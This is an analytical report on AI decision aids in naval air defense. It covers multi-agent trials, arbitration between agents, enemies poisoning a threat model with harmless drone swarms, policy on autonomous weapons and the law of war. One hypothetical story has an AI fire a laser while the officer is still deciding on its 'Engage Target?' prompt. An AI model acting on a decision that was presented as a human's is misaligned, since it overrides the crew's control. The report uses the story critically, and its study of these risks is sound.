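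Britain has tried AI in tasks closer to the decision to fire. In 2021 the Royal Navy tested two programs, Startle and SYCOIEA, aboard HMS Dragon and HMS Lancaster during Formidable Shield, a missile defense exercise off Scotland. Startle monitors the air picture and alerts operators to possible threats. *Intelligent Ship Phase 2* (Cooke and Tate, 2023) describes SYCOIEA as a research demonstrator that uses AI to judge whether tracks are threats and then recommends a response. Depending on the mode, the operator either accepts the recommendation (human in the loop) or has a chance to veto it (human on the loop). Its developers built it for air defense and later extended it to ships and submarines. Like the Mountain Top tests, a trial against exercise targets does little to show whether the software would avoid targeting an airliner.

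The US Navy's Integrated Combat System is meant to give every ship the same software, so that a group of ships can fight as one. Its decision aids would let the ships' combat systems work out a shared course of action based on each ship's position and remaining missiles. When Eckstein (2023) reported on the system in *How the US Navy is creating the 'nirvana of one combat system'*, it was still a concept, but the director of surface warfare expected it to become a formal program within two or three years.

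Plans for AI at headquarters are broader. *U.S. Navy embedding AI into Maritime Operations Centers, admiral says* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the Navy wants AI in its Maritime Operations Centers, which direct fleet operations, to anticipate an enemy's actions and recommend responses in near real time. Advice from a headquarters can affect a warship's crew long before a missile appears, for example by determining where the ship is stationed.

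| System | Status | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligent Perception System | Ordered for five US destroyers, October 2026 | Detects and identifies vessels |
| Startle | Trial at sea, 2021 | Detects possible threats and alerts operators |
| SYCOIEA | Trial at sea, 2021; research demonstrator, 2023 | Evaluates threats and recommends responses |
| Integrated Combat System aids | Concept, 2023 | Recommend responses for a group of ships |
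| AI in Maritime Operations Centers | Being introduced, 2026 | Predicts enemy actions and recommends plans |

Shephard Media's *Artificial intelligence* reports that Britain has also integrated Saga, an AI product from the company Whitespace, into the carrier HMS Prince of Wales. An AI tool aboard a warship may have nothing to do with its weapons, so Saga's installation is little evidence that AI is used in engagements. The German language model and the Australian bidding method for assigning interceptors ran only in simulations. Peck's *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the Pentagon was still looking for AI that could reduce the confusion of missile defense.

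### The 2026 war with Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026. HSToday's *Algorithmic Warfare in the Iran Conflict* relays a Reuters report, based on one source, that the Pentagon used Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, during the strikes. Claude's role is classified. The Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare* reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the operation, said AI tools sifted vast amounts of data in seconds so that leaders could decide faster. He was describing support for commanders, not a ship's combat system.

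American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. If ten teams had shared the review, each would have had about 14 minutes per target. Planners had chosen many of the targets over months, but a target that appears during a campaign gets no such preparation. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* warns that when people and machines depend on each other but work at different speeds, the technology may come to drive human decisions.

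The destroyer USS Frank E. Petersen Jr. fended off scores of Iranian missiles and drones, according to *After 40 days of combat, Navy destroyer returns home* (Hlad, 2026). *Sea drones strike Iranian port in combat first for US* (Barrett, 2026) reports that three Corsair unmanned boats hit a maintenance facility for submarines and ships. Neither event is evidence that a machine-learning model identified a threat or chose a target, because conventional software can guide interceptors, and an unmanned boat can follow a preset route or a remote operator's commands.

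### Eleven programs on one simulated warship

The most detailed public account of AI in a warship's command team comes from Intelligent Ship, a project of Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. Its researchers studied how several AI programs, or agents, could work with one another and with a crew. In the second phase, which ended in 2022, they connected ten agents and SYCOIEA in a simulated combat information center, which the British call an operations room.

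| Agent | Its job |
|---|---|
| KNOT | Turns written naval orders into data that other agents can search |
| GALILEO | Breaks a mission into tasks and allocates them to agents |
| AFPO | Tests plans, and raises an alert if events depart from the chosen one |
| TACNAV | Recommends safe courses |
| ACE | Manages power and propulsion |
| IBIS | Recommends which damage to repair first |
| Red Mirror | Predicts what the enemy will do |
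| Blue Mirror | Estimates how predictable the ship itself is |
| SYCOIEA | Evaluates threats and recommends responses |
| CIAO | Chooses between conflicting recommendations |
| IRIS | Displays information and recommendations to the operator |

The agents exchanged data through the ISAIN network. Different companies had written them in different programming languages, so ISAIN translated each agent's messages into a shared format. An agent could request information or a task through the network without addressing a particular agent. This made it easier to add agents, but the developers still had problems because the agents handled time, headings and position differently. Ships have to resolve similar differences before they can share tracks.

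The agents needed information from one another, for example during an air attack. SYCOIEA might recommend a weapon that could fire only if the ship turned. TACNAV would calculate whether the turn risked a collision, and ACE whether the engines had enough power for it. After a hit, IBIS could predict which equipment the crew would be able to restore, and the other agents could change their advice accordingly.

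Blue Mirror raised a different concern because it predicted the ship's course well using only what an enemy could see. Cooke and Tate point out that a ship obeying the international rules for avoiding collisions is bound to be fairly predictable, and that a crew at war might deliberately ignore those rules. If software always gives the same advice in the same situation, an enemy who learns the pattern can plan around it.

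### When agents disagree

CIAO compared conflicting recommendations and advised the operator which to follow. It used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns from rewards and penalties.

In a hypothetical case, SYCOIEA recommends steering east to give a weapon a clear shot, while TACNAV recommends steering north-northeast to avoid a tanker. Each possible course has a score from 0 to 1 for defense and another for safe navigation.

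| Course | Defense | Navigation | Total, equal weights | Total, 80% weight on defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| East (090°) | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.65 | **0.80** |
| Northeast (060°) | 0.7 | 0.7 | **0.70** | 0.70 |
| North-northeast (030°) | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.42 |

With equal weights the arbitrator recommends the compromise, and with more weight on defense it recommends an action with a greater risk of collision. In this example an officer could see the weights and object to them. In a program that has learned from rewards, the weights may not be written down anywhere, and the balance between the two risks depends on how heavily its designers penalized a collision compared with a missile hit.

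In *Human Autonomy Teaming in Naval C2*, Tate and Cooke describe how the third phase developed this idea. The ship might need several arbitrators, such as one that chooses between two navigation agents and another above it that checks the chosen course against the available power. The researchers considered using hand-written rules, optimization, reinforcement learning or Bayesian methods, depending on how quickly each decision had to be made and how well the software had to explain it. Another program would manage the arbitrators.

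Arbitration can catch a mistake only if another agent makes a different recommendation. In the second phase, the researchers could compare agents' recommendations only in navigation, because most areas had just one agent. If SYCOIEA had mistaken an airliner for an attacker, there was no second threat evaluation agent to produce a different assessment.

Two AI systems can also make conflicting recommendations because they are protecting different things. *Evaluation of the Safety Risks in Developing and Implementing Automated Battle Management* (Cruz, Hoopes and colleagues, 2021), by a student team at the US Naval Postgraduate School, describes a hypothetical attack in which bombers launch cruise missiles at an airfield. A strategic system recommends attacking the bombers, while the local system recommends stopping the missiles already in flight. Both recommendations are reasonable, so someone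 has to decide in advance which system takes priority when there is no time for discussion.

### How officers fared with the agents

The British researchers held four evaluations, with the laboratory's military advisers acting as captain, air warfare officer, principal warfare officer, officer of the watch and marine engineer. In the scenario, a hostile state was blockading the English Channel, and the Intelligent Ship went ahead of a British carrier group to gather information. The final evaluation had five runs. In some, the agents worked separately and each advised an operator, while in others they exchanged data through ISAIN.

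| What the researchers measured | Change when the agents shared data |
|---|---|
| How rushed the operators felt | Less rushed |
| Mental effort | Probably lower |
| Operators' awareness of the situation, in planning and transit | Lower |
| General willingness to trust automation | Probably lower |
| Talking | Generally less |

The network apparently made the operators' work easier but left them less aware of what was happening. Cooke and Tate suggest that people may lose awareness when they hand over planning. An officer who plots the airways by hand, for instance, will probably remember them when an unknown aircraft appears in one.

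Five runs with a few people can only suggest such effects, and Cooke and Tate call the results "indicative". The officers had little training on the agents and never swapped roles. Practice could also have affected the results, but the report describes the networked runs as coming first in one place and second in another, so it is unclear which arrangement practice would have favored.

Operators in the first two evaluations kept using voice to check that the software was doing what they had asked, because many automatic processes gave them little or no confirmation. The team built a dashboard to provide that confirmation, but the laboratory's servers could not run it alongside the agents in the final evaluation. Tate and Cooke add that operators trusted the system less and understood the situation less well when they could not tell whether an agent had no answer or was still calculating.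 During an air attack, a crew waiting for advice that will never come loses time it could have used to decide for itself.

In the third phase, the designers therefore started with the people. They worked out what an air defense team has to do and proposed new roles instead of adding agents to existing ones. They also looked for "hot spots", moments when a decision is complex or urgent enough to strain the team, and asked whether at each one software should act alone, assist or only advise. By the end of the project, nobody had tested the system on realistic data, with the noise, gaps and false echoes of a real ship's sensors.

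### Simple methods for 28 steps

Software designers have many kinds of AI to choose from. Johnson, Green and colleagues, in *Mapping Artificial Intelligence to the Naval Tactical Kill Chain*, divided an engagement into 28 functions, from first detection to judging the result, and asked which of eight methods suited each one. The researchers, at the Naval Postgraduate School, gave each method +1, 0 or −1 on four questions:

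- Does it produce the right kind of output, such as a number or a category?
- Can it learn from the data available for that function?
- Can it explain its answer as well as the function requires?
- Does it suit the number of inputs?

For example, clustering, which groups similar data, scored a total of 4 for "confirm impact" (checking whether a weapon hit), while a neural network scored −1.

The final map includes only four methods, all fairly simple. Clustering ranked first for 11 functions. Association, which finds if-then patterns in data, ranked first for seven, and linear regression, which predicts a number, for six. For the other four functions, including identifying a target and selecting an attack option, association tied for first with logistic regression, which estimates the chance that something belongs to a category.

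Neural networks scored poorly only partly because they do not explain their outputs. Without the explainability question, clustering would still have outscored the neural network 3 to 0 on confirming an impact. The researchers expected the data for that function to be unlabeled, and they considered neural networks poorly suited to learning from unlabeled data.

The map is a useful starting point for designers, but the researchers assigned the scores by judgment and did not test the methods on naval data. Some of the results are questionable, such as the recommendation to use association for verifying the rules of engagement. Patterns in past engagements show what crews did, which may differ from what their orders allowed. A navy already has those orders in writing, so hand-written rules seem a better choice for this check.

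### A model that has met only harmless drones

Cruz and colleagues describe an imaginary Aegis destroyer whose AI has observed many drone swarms, all harmless and probably there to watch the ship. A smaller swarm approaches, the AI does not recognize it as a threat, and the drones attack. The software learned accurately from its data, but the data contained no attacks.

An enemy could create this situation deliberately by sending harmless swarms until the model learns to ignore them. One simple way to estimate the chance that the next swarm will attack is

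P = (k + 1) / (n + 2)

where n is the number of swarms so far and k is the number that attacked. After eight harmless swarms the estimate is 10%, and after 98 it is 1%. The enemy has reduced the estimate tenfold by flying 90 more surveillance missions. The formula assumes that the next swarm will resemble the earlier ones, and an enemy who chooses when to attack can make that assumption false.

A crew can become complacent in the same way. But an officer who reads that the enemy has begun arming its drones can change their mind at once, while a model can use that report only if its designers gave it a way to do so. Cruz and colleagues recommend updating the training data every month. This would help with a new type of drone, but if the enemy is supplying misleading examples, the model would learn from them sooner.

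Learned models can also be confidently wrong about things they have never encountered. Suppose a camera system knows only fishing boats, tankers and warships, and it sees an unmanned attack boat. It gives "fishing boat" a score of 5, "tanker" 2 and "warship" 1. Many classifiers convert such scores into probabilities with the formula

pᵢ = e^(sᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(sⱼ)

where sᵢ is the score for category i. The result here is a 94% probability that the boat is a fishing boat. That figure means only that the boat looks much more like a fishing boat than like a tanker or a warship, since "attack boat" was not among the choices. A hand-written rule can fail on an unfamiliar object too, but a crew can write a final rule that labels anything else "unknown". The designers of a learned model have to build in a way for it to recognize that an object is unfamiliar, and then test whether it works.

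The faculty researchers who oversaw this work, Johnson, Miller and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Machine Weapons Engagement Decisions*, trace the risks to the unpredictability of systems that learn, the quality of their data, and the way people work with them. They propose four kinds of remedy, to which a warship might give these forms:

- **Inherently safe design:** the AI can recommend a shot but has no connection to the launcher.
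- **Safety reserves:** the system demands more evidence than it strictly needs before it labels a track hostile.
- **Safe failure:** if the model stops working, the ship returns to hand-written rules and the display tells the crew.
- **Procedural safeguards:** operators check certain labels against a second source.

Requiring a human to authorize firing would not have prevented the USS Vincennes from shooting down an airliner, because the crew fired after misidentifying it. A system's wrong recommendation can do as much harm as an automated launch command if the crew believes it.

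### New software in the middle of a deployment

Navies used to update combat software mainly when ships were in port. In *War on Iran gives U.S. Navy real-time view of combat system performance* (Taylor, 2026), Rear Admiral Thomas Dickinson, who runs the Navy's combat system programs, said his office had learned to send improvements to ships at sea. His main example was defense against drones, where the Navy found a gap, experimented, and delivered a new capability to deployed ships. He credited the faster pace to automated tests and virtual copies of ships' systems.

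Dickinson was talking about combat software in general. Updates are harder to check when the software uses learned models. When an officer changes a speed limit in a rule from 500 knots to 450, the crew can work out which tracks the change will affect. Retraining a model may change its output for many kinds of contact at once, including some that nobody meant to change. A new version might label 970 of 1,000 test contacts correctly, up from 950, but recognize only 12 of the 20 ferries among them, down from 19. That version is more accurate overall but worse for a crew in a strait full of ferries. The crew needs results for each type of contact and time to try the new version before relying on it.

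The US Navy also wants its ships to supply training data for AI models. Under its DECK program, ships record what their sensors detect so that engineers can retrain the models. Navy Secretary John Phelan said this would turn ships into "learning systems", according to FedTech's *WEST 2026* (2026). The prototype collected thousands of hours of data, and Applied Intuition's camera system will continue collecting it and receive updates by radio. Data from real patrols should make the models better at recognizing ordinary traffic, but somebody has to label it correctly. If a crew accepts a wrong label and the engineers train on it, the next version will repeat the mistake with more confidence.

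Ships may also receive updates at different times, so two destroyers could be running different versions and label the same boat differently. If they run the same version, they will tend to make the same mistakes.

### Advice a crew cannot trace

An operator in the Intelligent Ship might see a recommended course without knowing that it depended on one agent's threat ranking, another's estimate of engine power and a third's choice between them. Tate and Cooke want operators to be able to "drill down" through a recommendation to see what produced it. This would help a crew planning the next day's transit, but an operator under attack has time for one or two facts at most, so the designers have to decide in advance which to show.

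John Babick asks for similar information in *What a Destroyer XO Should Demand from Onboard AI in 2027* (July 2026). The XO (executive officer) is a ship's second in command. When a maintenance tool marks a fault as urgent, Babick wants sailors to see which past failures prompted the warning and the model's confidence level. A threat evaluation tool could do the same by listing the evidence behind each rating, as Liebhaber and Feher recommended.

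### The argument for speed and the need for a fallback

Navies want AI because attacks are becoming too fast and complicated for people to handle alone. Phelan said in February 2026 that the complexity of the battlespace "exceeds human cognition alone", and Tate and Cooke expect threats to become faster, more numerous and harder to identify. Jones, Kress and colleagues (2020), in *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Air and Missile Defense (AMD)*, modeled the time available for each step of an engagement. They simulated people deciding alone under low stress, people deciding with AI assistance under moderate stress, and full automation under high stress.

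The veto window of about eight seconds against a fast sea-skimming missile supports their concern. It is a stronger argument for automating the response to a missile the crew has already identified than for automating the identification of a slow, high aircraft, which may be in view for many minutes.

Cruz and colleagues open their report with a story meant to show what AI could do. A young officer on night watch sees a warning that a missile is heading for an aircraft carrier, with the question "Engage Target?" While he is telephoning the captain, the AI fires a laser and destroys the missile. The AI saves the carrier, but it makes a decision that the display had presented as the officer's. A crew that sees that question needs to know whether the system will hold fire if they don't answer.

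In July 2026 the acting Navy secretary, Hung Cao, signed a strategy for an "AI-first" fleet (Host, 2026, *Wash100 Award Winner Hung Cao Signs Navy Data and AI Weaponization Strategy*). According to The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk*, the strategy calls for language models and AI agents aboard warships, and treats moving too slowly as riskier than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not reliably do what people intend. Its main measure of success is the average time between capturing new data and producing a military response. A quick response to a misidentified airliner would improve that average, so the Navy would also need to measure mistakes.

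Babick starts with daily life on a destroyer, where sailors may work six hours on and six hours off for weeks. He asks whether the AI will work when the satellite link fails, whether sailors will trust it enough to use it while still thinking for themselves, and whether losing it in a major battle would leave them unprepared. He wants tools with clear limits that run on the ship's own computers. He proposes modest first uses, such as finding patterns in maintenance records, summarizing logs, and bringing up the right instructions during a fire or flood. Someone usually has time to notice an error in a log summary.

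Under the Navy's strategy, AI must work even when an enemy has cut off the ship's communications, and Babick agrees. Running the software aboard the ship solves that problem, but it does not help if the ship's computers lose power or an update goes wrong. Warships generally keep a manual mode for such failures. Tate and Cooke warn that a manual mode may not always be possible, because future systems may be too complex for people to operate by hand and crews may be smaller.

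If each operator can watch 10 tracks unaided, three operators can watch 30. With AI, one operator might manage all 30, and a navy could move the other two to different work. If the software fails during a raid, nobody is watching 20 of the tracks. A navy that wants its crews to be able to fight without AI has to keep enough trained people aboard to do the work unaided, and have them practice regularly with the software switched off.

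## Rules on human judgment and responsibility for naval weapons

National policy and the law of war govern when a crew may let software fire and who is responsible afterwards. The United States has the most detailed public policy. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), which replaced a 2012 directive, mainly requires designers to build weapons that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

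The directive sets no fixed level of human judgment. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) quotes a 2018 US government paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term, because the right level can differ between weapons, situations and even functions of the same weapon. Human judgment is broader than manual control. It covers how, when, where and why to use a weapon, so a captain can exercise much of it hours before a launch. This suits a ship that may have seconds to respond, but it makes it hard to say when a captain has exercised too little judgment.

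### How the definitions apply to Aegis

The directive classifies weapons by what the operator does, however simple or advanced the software is.

| Category | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | Engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected | Aegis in semi-auto |
| Autonomous | Once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator | A missile that finds its own target after launch |
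| Operator-supervised autonomous | An autonomous weapon designed so that operators can stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable | Aegis in auto-special |

A "specific target group" can be a particular flight of enemy aircraft, but not a type of aircraft. A doctrine statement that tells Aegis to engage any low, fast, hostile track therefore describes a class of targets without selecting any. When the software is allowed to launch missiles under that rule, the ship is using an autonomous weapon, even though people wrote the rule. If the crew switches back to semi-auto, the same weapon system is semi-autonomous again.

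"Operator-supervised" describes the weapon's design. A system with a working override still qualifies when a supersonic missile leaves nobody time to use it.

### The exemption for crewed ships

Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior Pentagon officials before formal development and again before fielding. The directive exempts a weapon that defends a crewed ship if it meets these conditions:

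- An operator supervises it.
- It engages materiel, meaning objects and not people.
- It is for local defense.
- It is for intercepting time-critical attacks, or saturation attacks that would overwhelm the defenders.

Phalanx easily fits the exemption. Scharre (2023), in *NOTEWORTHY*, reads "materiel" as including aircraft, vehicles, rockets and missiles. He led the group that drafted the 2012 directive, so his reading carries some weight. On that reading, even a crewed bomber counts as materiel, and the exemption covers automatic fire at it.

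The 2023 version also widened the exemption. The old exemption required people to be near the weapon, where they could shut it down by hand, while the new one allows "networked" defense from elsewhere. According to Scharre, the Pentagon could now put a supervised system such as Aegis on an uncrewed vessel without senior approval. The supervisor would then depend on a radio link that an enemy might jam.

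Exempt weapons skip only the senior review. The requirements for human judgment, testing and legal review still apply. The exemption depends on how a crew uses the weapon. Firing automatically at a missile 20 km away is clearly local defense, but doing so at a patrol aircraft 150 km away that is not attacking anyone probably isn't, and would need senior approval. The directive does not define "local", so many cases in between are unclear. Outsiders can't easily learn how officials decide them, because the Pentagon has disclosed little about how it applies the directive or which weapons it has reviewed, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

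### Testing, and testing again after an update

Testers must try a weapon in realistic conditions against opponents who adapt. The weapon must complete an engagement within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or request operator input. The 2012 version required testing to "ensure" these results, while the 2023 version requires "sufficient confidence" in them, which Scharre calls a softer standard.

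Displays must show trained operators which actions they have to take and which the system will take by itself. In the 2003 Patriot shootdown of an American F-18, such a display might have reminded the director that the units were in automatic mode.

After the first operational tests, engineers must check that each software change has left the critical safety features working. They must also test any new operating state, and may have to retest the whole system if they change how it transitions between states. The number of possible transitions grows quickly as modes are added. Four Aegis modes and two positions of the Fire Inhibit Switch make eight states, with up to 56 transitions (8 × 7). A fifth mode would make ten states, with up to 90 transitions.

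The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. Congress now requires written notice of any waiver within 30 days, including the reason for it and how long it will last, according to the text in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies.

The Pentagon is also speeding up other reviews. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that in September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told lawyers to review counter-drone weapons within 10 days of receiving the necessary information. The services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. The Navy could still conduct its own safety review of a weapon that the Army has tested over a desert base if reviewers treat firing it from a ship beneath an airway as a new use.

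### The order to update the directive in 2026

On June 5, 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and to review it every year. It calls for faster adoption of AI and the removal of unnecessary barriers, but also for systems that people can monitor and correct.

No revised directive appears to have been public by early December, so the 2023 version is the latest available. An unpublished revision is possible. In April, the Pentagon made an unannounced revision to its doctrine for choosing targets, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The law requires the Pentagon to notify the defense committees in Congress of any change to the directive within 30 days.

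Senator Ruben Gallego objected to the deadline in a letter to Hegseth a week after the order (Gallego, 2026). He warned that weaker safeguards could lead to more friendly fire and civilian deaths. He also feared that an enemy might trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing such an incident, leading the host country to restrict American bases or flights.

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the update should cover any software that selects targets and directs weapons, because people still tend to apply the definition only to the drone or missile. At sea, this would include a program that assigns threats to every ship in a force. If the ships fired on its orders without anyone's approval, a computer that might be miles from the launcher would have made the important choice.

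The Pentagon's 2026 dispute with Anthropic over limits on military use of its models showed that the definitions also matter to AI companies. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) describes a basic lack of agreement about what "autonomous weapons" means.

### British and NATO policy

A June 2022 policy statement on AI from Britain's Ministry of Defence requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. People can meet this requirement by supervising the weapon in real time or by setting limits beforehand. A British captain could therefore satisfy it by approving firing rules in advance, much as an American captain could.

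The two governments differ more over weapons they don't yet have. Britain has said it does not intend to develop fully autonomous weapons, while American policy does not prohibit any category of them. The difference may have little practical effect for a destroyer defending itself against missiles.

NATO's 2021 AI strategy commits members to principles that include lawfulness, accountability, traceability and the ability to switch off a system that behaves unexpectedly. These principles resemble those in the American directive, but NATO has no equivalent of the Pentagon's senior review, and each navy approves its own weapons. An allied air defense commander could therefore order two ships into automatic mode and find that one captain's national rules forbid it.

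### Telling civilians from attackers

The law of war applies regardless of a navy's policy. Attackers must distinguish military targets from civilians, aim only at military targets, and take precautions to avoid harming civilians. The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires "all reasonable precautions" in operations at sea and in the air. The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts a duty to take feasible precautions.

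The San Remo Manual of 1994, a non-binding restatement of the law of naval warfare by experts, gives more detail. It says that people who plan or carry out an attack should gather information about whether civilian objects are present. If they doubt whether an airliner is serving a military purpose, they should presume that it isn't. This presumption helps a crew that knows an aircraft is an airliner much more than a crew that has only an unidentified track.

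Which checks are feasible depends on the time available. A crew tracking a 340-knot aircraft at 10,000 feet may have more than 20 minutes to call it by radio, check the airline timetable, question other ships and send a fighter to look. A crew that has five seconds before it must fire at a supersonic missile can do almost none of this.

The duty still applies in the second case, because officers can take precautions when they write the firing rules and can leave automatic mode when the danger has passed. A captain who keeps the ship in automatic mode beneath a busy airway, long after the last warning of an attack, has failed to take a precaution that had very little downside.

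### When the information came from someone else

The directive requires "appropriate care" from everyone who authorizes, directs or operates a weapon, so more than one person may be at fault. U.S. Navy Regulations make the captain's responsibility for the ship "absolute", even after the captain delegates authority. A captain who fires because a frigate's crew 30 miles away mislabeled a track is still responsible to the Navy for the shot.

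Criminal guilt is a separate matter, and an honest and reasonable mistake about a target is generally not a war crime. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, commanders can be guilty of their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known about them and failed to prevent or punish them. The statute of the International Criminal Court contains a version of this rule, but the United States has not joined the court.

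The doctrine fits software badly because a program can't commit a crime. If Aegis shoots down an airliner under a badly written rule, there may be no crime by a subordinate that the captain should have prevented. A prosecutor would have to examine the captain's own choices, such as enabling automatic fire while knowing that the rule could cover airliners. Human Rights Watch (2023) thinks the directive doesn't adequately address several concerns, including accountability.

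A defense official gave the Pentagon's answer in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*: responsibility for lawful use rests with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself". This identifies who is responsible but not how much they must check. That depends on what they know, as these illustrations suggest:

| What the captain knows about a "hostile" label from another ship | What reasonable care might require |
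|---|---|
| The link is working, and the missile will arrive in 30 seconds | Relying on the label |
| The link is working, and the aircraft is 15 minutes away | Asking the other ship how it identified the aircraft |
| IFF has been failing, and friendly aircraft are due back | Confirming by voice, and giving little weight to a missing reply |
| The label comes from new software that nobody has tested on airliners | Keeping that label out of any automatic firing rule |

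A captain can't know about every fault, so reporting matters. If another ship's crew notices that its IFF is unreliable but tells no one, a captain who receives that ship's tracks may act reasonably and still shoot down a friendly aircraft.

A government can also compensate victims without anyone being convicted. Iran took the United States to the International Court of Justice over Flight 655, but the two countries settled in 1996, so the court never ruled on whether the shooting was lawful. The United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the victims' families without admitting legal liability.

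### The dispute over "in the loop"

Horowitz (2025), whose Pentagon office rewrote Directive 3000.09, says in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that American policy does not require a human in the loop. The phrase does not appear in the directive, and he says his office left it out on purpose. American officials often say that policy does require a human in the loop, and the official who spoke to NOTUS attributed this requirement to the directive.

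Horowitz thinks the phrase misleads in two ways. It suggests continuous supervision, which even many ordinary guided missiles don't get after launch. It also confuses the commander who authorizes a mission with the operator who approves a shot. He would rather emphasize that a person is always responsible for using force. With Phalanx, for example, a commander authorizes the gun's use and an operator switches it to automatic.

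That is accurate, but it sets a low standard. When USS Jarrett's gun hit USS Missouri in 1991, human judgment was present in Horowitz's sense because someone had put the gun in automatic mode. That person judged that the ship might need protection from missiles, but did not decide to fire at chaff with a battleship nearby.

Deveraux (2026), in *A Human-Centric Framework*, a monograph for the US Army War College, agrees that the argument about loops concentrates too much on the last moments of a strike. Deveraux finds that the directive explains how to develop autonomous weapons but gives commanders little guidance on using them. He wants the Pentagon to define human judgment across the whole engagement, under four headings:

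- **Certification:** the people who plan for and use the weapon have trained on it.
- **Authority:** a commander completes a proper planning process before approving its use.
- **Restrictions:** planners limit the targets and situations, using a checklist for each mission.
- **Accountability:** commanders report and investigate mistakes, and others learn from them, much as in aviation safety.

Supporters of a treaty want limits that a government can't waive or rewrite by itself. The International Committee of the Red Cross argues that autonomous weapons can be unpredictable in a way that a bullet is not, and that machines should never make life-and-death decisions. In 2021 it proposed banning unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and restricting the rest, for example by allowing their use only where no civilians are present. The US government has replied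 that automated targeting can be more accurate and so reduce civilian deaths.

Suppose a cruiser is in automatic mode in a strait beneath an air route. At 14:00 the captain approves a rule to engage any track labeled hostile within 20 miles. At 02:00 the next day, another ship's crew labels an airliner hostile, and the cruiser fires on it.

| Standard | Did the cruiser comply? | What might have saved the airliner |
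|---|---|---|
| Human judgment, as Horowitz describes it | Arguably, since the captain chose the rule and the mode | A captain who judged the rule too broad |
| A human in the loop for every shot | No | An operator who questioned the label |
| Deveraux's four headings | Only if the planners had allowed for civil traffic | A rule that excluded the airway |
| The Red Cross proposals | Probably not, because civilians were present | Keeping automatic mode off in the strait |

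Requiring approval for each shot would help only if the operator looked beyond the label, which the crew of USS Vincennes largely failed to do. Deveraux's checklist seems more promising because it makes officers think about airliners while they have time. But he leaves most restrictions to each mission's planners, and a careless planner could overlook the airway. The Red Cross limit is firmer, but crews most need automatic defenses in places like the Red Sea, where merchant ships and airliners are common.

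If a supersonic missile were approaching a ship in the open ocean, with no civil traffic nearby, every standard would probably allow the ship to fire automatically except the one that requires a human to approve each shot. The ship could be lost while waiting for that approval.

American doctrine is moving away from human approval of each action. The April 2026 targeting doctrine describes current systems as having a human in the loop, and future ones as systems "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It also states that the speed of war may require completely autonomous systems. When asked about the doctrine, the Pentagon repeated that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

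### The UN talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as booby traps and blinding lasers. In 2019 they adopted principles that keep humans responsible for using these weapons. Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter* reported that they failed to agree on binding limits at a 2021 review conference, and that Russia and the United States were among those opposed. The American delegation preferred a non-binding text to clarify existing law.

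The next review conference ended in Geneva on November 21, 2026. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Ireland, had proposed negotiations on a binding agreement. About 100 countries supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block a decision.

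The compromise gives a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said that a binding agreement was still possible. The Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate a treaty, which 163 states had called for in a UN General Assembly committee the month before. Campaigners were harsher, and one described the outcome in WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* as "pushing the can down the road for two more years."

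Supporters could instead write a treaty outside the convention, as governments did with anti-personnel mines. It would bind only the countries that joined. Two allied ships could then serve under the same air defense commander, with one captain free to use automatic mode and the other legally barred from it.
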